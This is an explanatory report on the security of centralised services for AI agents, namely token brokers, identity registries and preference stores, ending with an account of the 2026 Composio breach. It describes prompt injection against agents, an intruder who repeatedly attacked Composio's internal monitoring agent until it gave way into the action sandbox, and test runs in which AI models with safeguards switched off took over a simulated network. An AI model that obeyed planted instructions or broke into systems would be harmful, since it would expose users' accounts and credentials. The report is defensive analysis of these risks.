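# Centralised trust intermediaries for AI agents: security risks and oversight benefits

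## What permission brokers, identity registries and preference stores do

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, sending an email or paying for something, as well as produce text. Delegation means that a person or organisation, the user, gives an agent authority to act for them within stated limits. This requires supporting systems, because the agent needs access to the user's accounts, the businesses it deals with may want to know whose agent it is, and the agent needs to know what the user wants.

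Three kinds of service meet these needs. A permission broker holds or issues an agent's access to other services and decides when the agent may use it. An identity registry records which agents exist, who is responsible for each and which cryptographic keys prove its identity. A preference store keeps a user's wishes, limits and personal context for agents to read. All three are trusted third parties in the security engineering sense, meaning that others must rely on them for the system to be secure and that they can break that security if they fail. One company may run all three inside a single product, but the following example treats them separately.

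### Booking a trip

Suppose a woman in Leeds has a conference in Lisbon and tells her agent to book the flights. The dates are in an email, her free days are in her calendar, and the flights will be charged to her card. The agent needs access to all three, and then it has to deal with an airline.

The crudest way for her to give an agent access to her account is to share her password. The agent can then reach everything in the account, and she cannot revoke that access without changing the password for herself too. Agents still use passwords. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that Dots, the personal agents in OpenAI's ChatGPT, can fill in website logins from a password manager if the user allows it. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) points out that, to the website, this looks like the person logging in.

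For email and calendar there is a better way, a standard called OAuth. It lies behind the screens on which an app asks for access to a Google or Microsoft account, and in its usual form it runs like this:

1. The agent's service sends the traveller's browser to a page that belongs to her email provider, along with a list of what the agent wants to do.
2. She signs in on that page, so the agent never sees her password. She reads the list and clicks "Allow".
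3. The provider sends her browser back to the agent's service with a one-time code.
4. The agent's service presents the code to the provider, with proof that it is the service she approved, and receives an access token.

An access token is a string of data that gives access to a service within set limits, without the user's password. The list of actions it permits is its scope. Usually, anyone who has the token can use it. Access tokens tend to expire within hours, so the provider often also issues a refresh token, a longer-lived string that can be exchanged for new access tokens without asking the user again.

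Scopes can grant an agent much more access than its task requires. The agent needs to read only a few messages to find the conference dates. In *The Hidden Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Morag (2026) connected a test Gmail account to a broker with permissive settings, and the scope covered reading, sending and deleting across the whole mailbox. An ordinary scope can also permit writing to a calendar, but it cannot confine the agent to the Lisbon trip or to £250. Those limits have to be set elsewhere.

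The broker keeps the tokens because the language model is a poor place to store them. The model reads emails and web pages written by strangers, and some of those contain planted instructions (an attack known as prompt injection) that may get it to give away whatever it holds. When the agent needs to see the calendar for March, it sends a request to the broker, which checks the request, attaches the token, forwards both to the provider and passes back the answer. The broker also renews the token when it expires.

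Meta's personal agent, Muse, works roughly this way. According to Meta's own account, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), each user gets a virtual machine in the cloud, and the agent runs in a walled-off part of it without ever seeing real credentials. Meta says that everything the agent exchanges with the outside world goes through Sentinel, a component the agent cannot override. Companies that build their own agents can buy the same service from an outside provider. Composio, one of the brokers that Morag examined, offers 1,043 integrations and more than 23,000 actions.

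When the agent finds a flight, the airline's website receives a request from a program that could be a fraudster's script or could be acting for a paying customer. The airline can check this with an identity registry, where the agent's operator files an entry that names the responsible party and gives a public key. The agent signs its request with the matching private key, which the operator keeps secret, and the airline tests the signature against the public key. Identification is the least developed part of the errand today. According to The Hacker News, Amazon blocks Muse because Muse does not identify itself as a bot while browsing. A registry that Amazon and Muse's operator both accepted could establish who the visitor is, but Amazon would still have to decide whether to allow it.

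A preference store saves a user from repeating the details an agent needs to choose between options, such as a traveller's budget, her liking for aisle seats and her refusal to fly before seven in the morning. In the consumer products, the store is mostly the vendor's own memory of the user. Keverenge mentions that a Dot can take a budget and a list of must-haves for a flat search, and can also draw on what ChatGPT already remembers about the user's work. 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, reports that users cannot delete a Dot's memories one at a time. An out-of-date budget could cost the user a lot of money, though an out-of-date seat preference does little harm.

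In the United States, a Dot can then pay through ChatGPT Wallet, though the user still approves every purchase. Once the traveller approves hers, the agent adds the flight to her calendar, which requires a wider permission scope than reading it did, and watches for schedule changes until March.

### Why an ordinary app needs less

Ordinary apps have used OAuth for well over a decade, many of them without a separate broker. A calendar app needs one grant from one provider, and its developer knows in advance what requests it will make. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of the basic differences between traditional programs and agents. Programmers specify most of a traditional program's workflow, whereas an agent can choose its own steps based on the task and what it reads along the way. When a user grants an agent access, nobody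 knows exactly which actions the task will require, so the easiest option is to request broad permissions.

There are also more accounts. In Morag's office example, an agent has to find the Salesforce customers who opened support tickets last week and notify their account managers in Slack. Before the agent can start, something has to obtain, store and refresh credentials for two companies' systems.

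Agents also run when nobody is watching. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between chats. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists uses such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and noticing that a television the user bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. These tasks require access that lasts for weeks, when the user may not be there to consent again. Sheasha writes that when Meta's staff first gave an agent their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, it "didn't always work out as planned".

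Agents also pass work to other agents. Muse launches what Sheasha calls "swarms of subagents", and Kim and colleagues describe systems in which one model plans the task and others carry out the steps. On the Lisbon errand, one subagent might read the conference email while another compares fares. If the main agent copies its token to both, the one comparing fares can also open the mailbox, which it doesn't need to do. A broker designed to do so can give each subagent only the access its part requires.

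Agents can work without a broker. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run on a person's own laptop and, according to The Hacker News, reach whatever that machine can access. This is relevant to criticism of brokers, since the realistic alternative may be an agent with access to the whole computer.

### How many people have connected an agent

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse since its release on 8 September. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, also reports that a quarter of them use it daily, most commonly for shopping, and that the average purchase is over $200. Fewer people use it regularly than have set it up. According to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, some weeks after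 the launch just over 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week, and just over 4 million used it in some way.

The larger number may matter more for security, because a refresh token can keep working after its owner stops using the app, until it expires or someone revokes it. Not everyone who sets up an agent links an account to it, but Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, reports that Zuckerberg named connecting email and calendars among the popular uses. Meta is building capacity for more than a billion users over the next few years.

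On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases, though Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that what they can do depends on which accounts a user opens to them. The number of people with a Dot is at most the number of paying ChatGPT subscribers, which is over 100 million, and is probably far lower. Spending through agents is still small. 송 puts AI's share of Black Friday payments at under 1%.

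### Three meanings of "centralised"

It is hard to discuss whether services like these should be centralised, because the word can mean three different things. One party may set the rules, such as which agents may take part and what they may do. One party may have custody, meaning it holds usable copies of other people's keys, tokens or data. Or the arrangement may work only while one party's servers are running. Central custody creates a risk of theft, dependence on one party's servers creates a risk of outages, and control over the rules lets a company shut out a competitor's agents.

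Muse is currently central in all three ways. Meta writes the rules, users' credentials are stored on machines in Meta's cloud, and the agents stop if those machines do. But the three can be separated. Сизов reports that Meta plans a "Confidential VM" that would prevent even Meta from viewing users' content. If it works as described, Meta would keep control of the rules and the servers but give up custody of that content.

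A standard can centralise rule-making without centralising servers or keys. Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a Personal Agent Protocol, which would define how consumers' agents deal securely with those of businesses. A small group of companies would write the rules, but every shop could run its own servers and keep its own keys, much as thousands of email providers follow the same email standards. A firm that stores sealed backup copies of its customers' keys centralises custody instead. It sets no rules, and its customers rarely need its servers to be running.

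### Six functions

The services also do several jobs, and these need not go together. On the Lisbon errand there are six.

- Registering is recording that the agent exists, who answers for it and which key is its own. The airline relies on this when it checks a signature.
- Issuing is signing the tokens or certificates that others accept as proof. The traveller's email provider issues the token for her mailbox. The broker only receives it.
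- Holding is custody of the token once it exists, and of the budget and seat preference too.
- Deciding is allowing or refusing a particular request at the moment the agent makes it. In Muse, requests to the outside world have to get past Sentinel. For a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, the user decides.
- Logging is keeping a record of what the agent did. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes a new activity view in ChatGPT that shows a Dot's background work and lets the user stop or redirect it. The email provider can keep a log of its own, though if the agent came in with a saved password that log may show only the traveller.
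- Revoking is cancelling a token, certificate or registration before it expires. Stopping a task does not do this.

Morag's test shows that whoever holds a token may not be able to revoke it. A customer that suspects a leak can change the key it uses to log in to its broker, but any refresh tokens an attacker has already copied will keep working at Google or GitHub until someone cancels each grant there.

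A company that holds the tokens of ten million people can lose them all in one theft, but it may also be the only party able to halt a misbehaving agent everywhere at once. Which of the six functions should a single party perform for many agents, and does it need to control the rules, custody or servers to do so?

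## How concentrating trust changes the risk of failure

A designer can appear to solve a hard problem by adding a party that everyone relies on, such as a registry to vouch for agents or a broker to keep their tokens. In *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (2001) objected to this habit. He had worked on building a certificate authority, a company that vouches for who holds a given cryptographic key, and had concluded that this supposedly simple part of the system caused most of its cost and risk.

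### Szabo's argument

The reasoning has five steps.

1. Commercial security means protecting privacy, property and contracts in practice. Anything that makes a violation more likely is a security hole, and it stays one when a designer assumes it away.
2. A design that needs a trusted third party can fail because that party fails. It therefore has a hole, however good its cryptography.
3. Cryptography cannot plug this hole. That takes vetted staff, audits, physical security and lawyers, which stay expensive while the cost of running software falls towards nothing.
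4. Designers leave the third party's cost out of the account. They compare protocols by elegance or computing time and treat the third party as given, so a prototype tells them nothing about the largest expense.
5. Designers should therefore start from the third party, estimate what it will cost and what it could break, and pick the protocol that needs it least, even if that protocol is more complicated.

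Szabo supports his claim about uncounted costs, the most original part of the essay, with the history of the web. Verisign, the most popular early certificate authority, could charge several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption code added a few dollars to the price of users' software. Applying for the certificate took far longer than configuring the encryption. Nobody could run a secure web server without a certificate, so the authorities also decided who could run one. Szabo thinks designers overlook all this partly because handing a problem to someone else is easier than solving it, and partly because many people would like to own an intermediary as successful as Visa. The subscription price of a broker for AI agents likewise leaves out the time its customers would spend cleaning up after a theft.

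Steps 1 and 2 are nearly true by definition. Szabo endorses a suggestion by Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others that engineers replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". The substitution is a good habit, and it correctly describes the traveller in Leeds as vulnerable to her broker. But she is also vulnerable to her own laptop, and Szabo grants that no protocol is entirely free of trust assumptions, so finding a vulnerability in one arrangement does not show that another has fewer.

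Szabo objects to inventing new intermediaries for new protocols, which the makers of AI agents are now doing, but does not want to abolish existing ones. Visa and the product-testing firm Underwriters Laboratories connect strangers who would otherwise have no reason to trust each other, and Szabo expects them to last.

Szabo adds that it is sometimes cheaper to leave a small security hole open. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, uses no certificate authority. The first time users connect to a machine, they accept its key without verifying it, and Szabo knew of no case of anyone exploiting this gap to spy on an SSH user. This works partly because people use SSH to reach the same few machines repeatedly. An airline deals with unfamiliar agents all day, so it would constantly be accepting unverified keys.

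### The case for specialists

One reply to Szabo is that someone has to guard the tokens, and a specialist may do it better than thousands of amateurs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that the systems with the most users are the best protected and the hardest to attack, while software with few users is much less well defended. A company with ten million customers can pay people to watch its network overnight, when a person running an agent at home is usually asleep.

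Szabo accepts part of this. A third party that deserves its reputation saves customers from having to judge for themselves, and users who have to deal with many small third parties soon lose track of which ones are good.

The reply is about how likely a breach is, whereas much of the worry about central services is about how much damage it would do. Both can be right, and simple arithmetic helps distinguish them.

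### Three ways to spread trust

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10 million people have given agents access to their accounts, and thieves have a 0.5% chance each year of breaking into any one store of tokens. If one company holds all the tokens, the expected loss (the average over many years) is 0.5% of 10 million, or 50,000 people a year. If 100 companies each hold the tokens of 100,000 people, the expected loss is the same.

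Concentrating the tokens in a single store makes breaches rarer but much larger. The single store has a 1 in 200 chance of being breached each year, and a breach means all 10 million people lose their tokens. With 100 stores, there is a 39% chance each year that thieves get into at least one, but they nearly always get into only one or two. The chance of a million people losing their tokens in the same year is below one in a billion, provided the break-ins are independent.

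The traveller faces the same 0.5% annual risk under both arrangements, but the difference matters to the companies that have to respond to a breach. After a total breach, Google and Microsoft would have to cancel millions of grants at once, and the thief could keep using each grant until they cancelled it.

The argument for specialists is that they are less likely to be breached than small companies. Suppose a large specialist has a 0.1% risk of a breach each year, while 100 small companies each have a 2% risk. The expected number of people affected is then 10,000 a year with the specialist and 200,000 with the small companies. The specialist still has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a total breach. The small companies would be the better choice only if a total breach did more than 20 times as much harm per person as a small one, which is possible but a lot to assume.

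Splitting a store limits the damage because each company holds only its own customers' tokens. Issuers of identity certificates are different. If airlines accept a certificate for any agent from any of 100 issuers, an intruder at one of them can forge a certificate for every agent in the world, including those that other issuers registered. This is an any-of-n arrangement, and DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that an intruder broke into in 2011, is the standard example. With n issuers and a yearly chance p of compromise at each, the chance that at least one fails is

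1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.5%, the chance that at least one issuer is breached is 0.5% with one issuer, about 5% with ten and about 39% with a hundred. The hundred token stores had the same 39% chance of at least one breach, but a typical breach there affected 1% of users, whereas a breach of any issuer undermines the whole system. Each extra issuer therefore raises the risk for every user, even if it is as competent as the rest. For 100 issuers to be as safe as one, each would have to be about a hundred times less likely to be breached. In return, users get a choice of issuers, so no single issuer can shut anyone out.

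Trust can also be spread so that several parties must act together. Secret sharing, for instance, can split a key among five holders so that any three can use it but two cannot. Suppose the holders have poor security, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that thieves compromise exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%, and including the cases of four or five brings the total to about 0.12%. This is about a quarter of the 0.5% risk for the single store.

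That result depends on the break-ins being independent. The five holders may rent from the same cloud provider or run the same software, in which case one flaw could expose all of them. If a tenth of each holder's 5% risk comes from a cause they all share, there is a 0.5% chance of losing all five at once. The separate risks add a little under 0.1%, for a total of about 0.6%, which is five times the earlier figure and slightly worse than the single good store. Adding more holders with the same weakness would not help, because the shared 0.5% would remain. If a tenth of the risk to each of the hundred token stores were shared, the chance of losing everything would rise from practically nil to one in 2,000.

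Spreading trust across several parties can help or harm, depending on whether one party's failure compromises part of the system, all of it, or nothing until other parties also fail. The effect also depends on how much the parties have in common.

### What makes a store worth attacking

The arithmetic so far treats a break-in as bad luck, like a house fire. Thieves choose their targets, though. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts from the fact that a criminal who wants money will attack only if the average gain exceeds the cost, where the cost includes finding suitable victims and turning stolen access into cash. Cost, in Herley's view, is the main brake on attackers. In its simplest form, the rule is to attack when

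chance of success × value of the target > cost of the attempt

Carlini and colleagues use a similar formula to explain why criminals mostly leave little-used software alone, even though it is weakly defended. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than an attack on one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.

The next table applies the rule to three ways of storing the same 10 million people's tokens. Again for illustration, we assume that each person's access is worth $2 to a thief and that smaller stores are easier to break into.

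| Arrangement | Value of each store to a thief | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected gain per attempt | People affected per year if thieves try every store once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 store of 10 million | $20 million | 2% | $400,000 | 200,000 |
| 100 stores of 100,000 | $200,000 | 10% | $20,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 stores of 1,000 | $2,000 | 20% | $400 | 2 million |

When an attempt costs $50,000, only the single large store is worth attacking. The 10,000 small stores lose nothing, despite having the worst defences, because attacking them isn't worth the cost. At $5,000 an attempt, attacking the stores in the middle row becomes profitable too. At $200, the small stores are also worth attacking, and they lose an average of 2 million people's tokens a year, ten times as many as the large store.

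The large store also faces more risk. The $50,000 that used to buy one attempt now buys 250. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 50 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because the second often fails for the same reason as the first and a watchful company will have reacted in between. Still, a company whose security was adequate against one serious attempt a year cannot count on its risk staying at 2% when it faces hundreds.

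A central store also saves attackers the work of finding valuable targets. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a criminal who puts effort into each victim needs victims whose value is above average, visible and concentrated. Mark Zuckerberg has told analysts how many users Muse has, so attackers can learn that it holds access to a great many accounts.

AI can raise the value in the formula as well as lower the cost. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a password from the name of the victim's dog. This may occasionally open a bank account, but finding a million dogs' names used to cost far more than the information was worth. A language model can read a million mailboxes. Carlini and colleagues tested this approach on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than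 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct. The language model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the scanner, at early 2025 prices. A broker's tokens often give access to mailboxes, so they become more valuable to attackers as reading email gets cheaper.

### How far the price has fallen

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that the danger lay mainly in cheap attacks on weak targets. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, suggests that models can now break into strong targets too. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with solid security controls and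 no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took over the network without human help in every run that finished, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50. At $168 an attempt, even the 1,000-person stores in the table would be worth attacking.

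Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The network had automated defences but no security team watching and responding. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they started roughly where an intruder already inside the network would, though without login credentials. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users. However, the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. The $168 covers only the use of the model. A criminal would also have to get round the safeguards, choose victims and sell what they stole.

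The missing security team is the most important of these conditions for the choice between specialists and amateurs. The models got into Zero Energy despite its careful design, which counts against any intermediary that relies on careful design alone. But a large company, unlike a small one, can afford people who notice an intruder and respond, and the test did not measure how much difference they make.

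Safeguards will not keep such abilities from criminals for long if open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up with closed models. An earlier AI Security Institute analysis, covered in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten. If that gap held, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by spring or early summer 2027. However, the institute warned that its finding did not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps.

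Attackers are already using cheaper tools. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about intrusions by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and attributed the lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents search exhaustively and learn from their failures immediately, so a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes".

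The NCSC's account is less dramatic than the Zero Energy results. The NCSC had seen attackers exploit only known weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the intrusions. The agents are also noisy, so defenders who look for them can spot them easily, at least until someone builds a stealthier framework. This again favours organisations with staff to look for them. The NCSC's account also describes fairly well what goes wrong with small stores. In *Cyber chief*, a news release from the same month, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds old flaws.

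The evidence strengthens the case for specialists, because amateurs can no longer count on being too small to attack. But it also weakens the case for concentration, because a single large store is a more valuable target than ever and now faces attackers who can keep trying.

### Outages

Intermediaries can also fail without anyone attacking them. When a task needs several services in sequence, it fails if any one of them is down. The Lisbon errand might need the broker, the identity registry, the preference store and the email provider. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are up 0.999⁴ of the time, or about 99.6%. The errand would then be impossible for about 35 hours a year, compared with about 9 if it needed only one service.

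Central servers can reduce this downtime. If one company ran all four services on the same machines, they would tend to fail together, and the traveller would again face about 9 hours of downtime. But everyone else's agents would stop during the same 9 hours.

The usual remedy for broker outages is a second broker that can take over from the first. If each is available 99.9% of the time and their failures are independent, both would be down together for about half a minute a year. However, both would need usable copies of the user's tokens, and a thief would need to break into only one of them. If each broker has a 0.5% yearly risk of theft, using two doubles the total risk to about 1%. Szabo describes the opposite trade-off in mix networks, which pass a message through a chain of relays to hide who sent it. One honest relay is enough to protect the sender's privacy, but the message is lost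 if any relay fails.

A Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 shows how redundant systems can fail together. Ventrata, a customer whose online checkout stopped working, copied Google's incident report in full to its own status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). A program called Service Control helps check requests from customers' software against policy, including usage limits, before Google's services act on them. It runs separately in each region, with its own local database, so a failure in one region should leave the others working.

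Google's engineers had added a new kind of usage check on 29 May. They released it region by region, as good practice requires, but nothing in the release triggered the faulty part of the code. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone entered a policy change with fields left blank by mistake. The databases copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

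Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. In some of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and recovery in one region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the knock-on effects lasted until after 6 p.m. Google could not post a notice for about an hour because its status page was also down, and some customers had lost the monitoring they would have used to find out what was wrong. Persona's *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) records that its identity-checking service stopped too, so a business that needed Persona to verify a customer could be held up by a policy check it did not know existed.

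In terms of the three meanings of "centralised", Google had distributed its servers but not its rules. One bad rule was copied everywhere at once, which made separate machines fail together. Google promised to roll out such data gradually in future, leaving time to catch errors. Gradual rollout is awkward for an agent broker, because an order to stop a dangerous agent is also a rule, and it ought to reach every region within seconds.

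### When the checker cannot answer

A system that relies on another service to approve requests needs a rule for what happens when that service is down. It can refuse the requests, which is called failing closed, or allow them, which is called failing open. In June 2025 Google's Service Control in effect failed closed, and Google committed in its report to changing this so that requests can still go through when one check breaks. This is sensible for usage limits, because a customer who exceeds a quota for an hour does little harm compared with the outage.

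The choice between failing open and failing closed is harder for permissions. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests a year, one of which the broker should refuse, and the broker is down 0.1% of the time. If outages come at random, failing closed blocks about ten legitimate requests a year, while failing open lets the bad request through about once in a thousand years, so failing open looks better. But an attacker who can knock the broker offline will do so just before making the bad request, and failing open will then let it through every time.

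Failing closed has its own weakness, since anyone who can take the broker down can stop every agent that depends on it. A designer can limit both problems by allowing some actions to continue without the broker and blocking others. If the broker stops responding, the traveller's agent might still be able to read her calendar but not buy the flight.

Access tokens already work as a partial compromise. BTW Media's *One policy every region* reports that the Google outage did not directly affect infrastructure that was already running, because it did not need a fresh decision. Similarly, if an agent held its own token, valid for an hour, and the email provider accepted it without consulting anyone, the agent could keep working through a 40-minute outage at the token's issuer. However, it could also keep working for up to an hour after someone had tried to stop it.

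## Permission brokers and the theft of stored access

An agent that holds its own token can keep working when its broker is down, but it can also give the token away. A permission broker usually keeps the token and makes each call for the agent. Thieves then can't get the token from the agent, but they can target the broker, which holds usable access to the accounts of everyone it serves.

### How a broker handles a token

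Products differ, but a broker working for the traveller in Leeds would go through roughly the steps below. The last column marks where a usable token is unencrypted, so that an intruder with access to that point could copy it.

| Step | What the broker does | Is the token in clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | Sends the traveller to her email provider's consent page, then receives an access token and a refresh token | Yes, on arrival |
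| Store | Encrypts both tokens and saves them in a database, keeping the encryption key somewhere else | No |
| Refresh | Decrypts the refresh token when the access token is about to expire, and exchanges it for a new one | Yes, briefly |
| Receive | Takes a request from the agent, such as "list the calendar entries for March", with a key that shows whose software is asking | No, the request doesn't contain the token |
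| Check | Looks up whether this agent may do this for this user, and refuses or asks the user if not | No |
| Call | Decrypts the access token, sends it to the provider with the request, and gives the agent only the answer | Yes, on the machine that makes the call |
| Log | Records who asked for what, when, and what happened | It shouldn't be, but careless logging can copy it |

Some services don't offer OAuth, so the user creates an API key on the service's website and pastes it into the broker. An API key is in effect a password for software. Many keys have no expiry date, so a stolen copy can stay useful for years.

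The encryption in the second step protects against someone who steals a backup or copies the database without the encryption key. It does much less against an intruder who takes over a program that has permission to decrypt. A broker has to keep such programs running all day to refresh tokens and make calls. Pipedream, a broker with more than 3,000 integrations, loads users' OAuth grants into short-lived virtual machines, one for each workflow, according to Adversa AI's *Pipedream Agent Security Risks*. This limits how many unencrypted tokens are in one place, but each machine must still hold the ones it is using.

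Brokers also can't use the standard protection for passwords. A website that only has to check a password can store a hash, a scrambled version that nobody can practically turn back into the original. The web automation company Apify began storing its API tokens as hashes after a break-in in November 2026 (Apify, *Security incident*, 2026). Hashing works for Apify because it issues the tokens and only has to recognise them when customers present them. A broker has to present the traveller's token to her email provider, which won't accept a hash, so the broker must be able to recover the original.

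### The case for brokers

The best argument for a broker is that the language model never sees the token, so an email with planted instructions cannot get the agent to reveal it. A fooled agent can still misuse the broker, for example by asking it to forward the traveller's bank statements, but the broker may refuse the request and will have a record of it either way. A thief with a copy of the refresh token can read the mailbox from another computer for months without using the broker, unless the provider has tied the token to a key that only the broker holds.

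The broker is also well placed to enforce limits that OAuth scopes cannot express, such as the traveller's £250 limit. A company with forty agents can set one rule for all of them and read one log when something goes wrong. Without a broker, it would have to write the rule into each agent and piece together a log from the records of every service the agents had used.

The alternative to a broker is often insecure. CraftedSignal's *Unscoped API Keys in AI Agent Frameworks* (2026) summarises an audit of 30 popular frameworks for building agents, including OpenClaw. The audit found that 93% relied on unscoped API keys as their only means of authentication, so any agent that could read a key could do everything the key allowed.

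Attackers also steal credentials in bulk from organisations that store their own. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* that one attacker took more than 50,000 passwords, tokens and keys from over 400 organisations, including Harvard University and the investment firm SoftBank. The victims had no intermediary in common, but they all ran servers on Node.js, a widely used program for web applications, so the thefts were not independent even though the credentials were stored separately.

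### The Composio breach

Composio sells its broker mainly to developers, who build agents for their own users. A connection is a token or API key for one user's account at an outside service, such as the code-hosting site GitHub. The developer's software uses a separate credential, a Composio API key, to make requests to Composio. A stolen connection gives a thief access to one account, whereas a stolen Composio key could in principle let the thief ask the broker to act on every account connected through that developer's project, without handling the tokens.

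On 21 May 2026, Composio (2026) disclosed that an intruder had got into its internal systems, in a bulletin it updated over the next six days. The intruder tried many machine-generated attacks until one worked against an internal AI agent that Composio used to monitor its systems and report broken connectors. From there the intruder reached the automated systems that repair connectors, and eventually ran their own code in the sandbox, the walled-off environment where Composio carries out the actions that customers' agents request. This is one of the most dangerous places in a broker to have an intruder, because the "call" step happens there.

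The intruder had also stolen OAuth tokens for some Composio employees' Gmail accounts, and used them to sign in to secondary systems that send login links by email. In *The Composio Breach*, Kapoor (2026) says that the intruder first got in this way and copied the API keys. Kapoor was writing for a company that sells protection against OAuth theft. Composio's own account doesn't say that the Gmail tokens came first, and says only that the intruder probably had access to the keys.

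The confirmed loss was 5,001 GitHub connections and 41 others, 19 of which were Composio's own test accounts. Composio put this at 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of about 1.7 million. A secondary cache (a temporary store that speeds up a system) also contained 5,241 API keys during the break-in.

The keys may matter more than the tokens, although there were similar numbers of each, because each GitHub token belonged to one account, while each key belonged to a developer who might have thousands of users. Before the breach, Composio also returned a connected account's access token in plain text if the developer had turned off a masking setting. It now hides the tokens regardless of this setting.

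Composio's advice to customers widened as the investigation went on. On the first day it cancelled all users' GitHub tokens and told the people affected to check their GitHub activity from a period of about eight hours that morning. At 5 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday 23 May, it said that API keys might also have leaked and asked every customer to replace them. Less than two hours later it made this compulsory, and any project still using an old key after 11 p.m. would stop working. That afternoon it recommended that all customers ask their own users to revoke every token and key they had connected.

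On 25 May, Composio added that one of the stolen GitHub tokens was its own and gave access to its production code. It disguised the code to make weaknesses harder to find, and took its dashboard offline while it began work on its login systems. It also asked more than 50 outside providers, including OpenAI and Shopify, to look for and cancel any exposed credentials.

Late on the first night, Composio told the makers of Hyperagent, an agent product, that the breach had affected the GitHub tokens of a few Hyperagent customers. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the makers' own investigation then found more unusual activity in their Composio account, and that they switched off every Composio integration on 23 May. Mintlify, another Composio customer, disabled the affected features of its Slack agent and its workflow product.

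### Who could cancel the stolen access

Composio could cancel OAuth tokens at around 100 services, because those providers let an app revoke its own grants. It could cancel API keys at only six, including Cloudflare and Vercel. For most other keys, someone had to sign in to the service and delete the key. Hyperagent told its users that neither it nor Composio could do this for them.

Google also refused some requests to revoke tokens. When a company's administrator has approved an app for the whole organisation, Google can answer that the token "is not revocable" even though the token still works. The administrator then has to remove the app. Composio put the share of connections it couldn't revoke at under 5%. If that means 5% of all the connections it held, the number could be as high as 85,000.

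Many users would probably have pressed "disconnect", which may not help. Composio warned that deleting a connection on its side doesn't guarantee that the provider will stop accepting the token, and Hyperagent gave its users the same warning. To be safe, the traveller in Leeds would have to open her Google account settings and look for an app called Composio. She might never have heard of it, since she signed up for a product with another company's name on it.

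Composio held every credential but could revoke only some of them. Its central position still helped, because over one weekend it cancelled tokens across about 100 services for customers who might have taken weeks to do so, or never done it. The problem was mostly the API keys, which gave Composio full use of an account but usually no way to revoke that access.

Hyperagent responded by building its own connections to common services such as GitHub and Google's office tools. Its users' credentials will then be in a smaller store, managed by a company whose business is making agents. The thefts from Node.js servers suggest that this is not necessarily safer.

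### Comparable thefts

Few of the other recent victims were brokers in the strict sense, but each held credentials or data for many customers.

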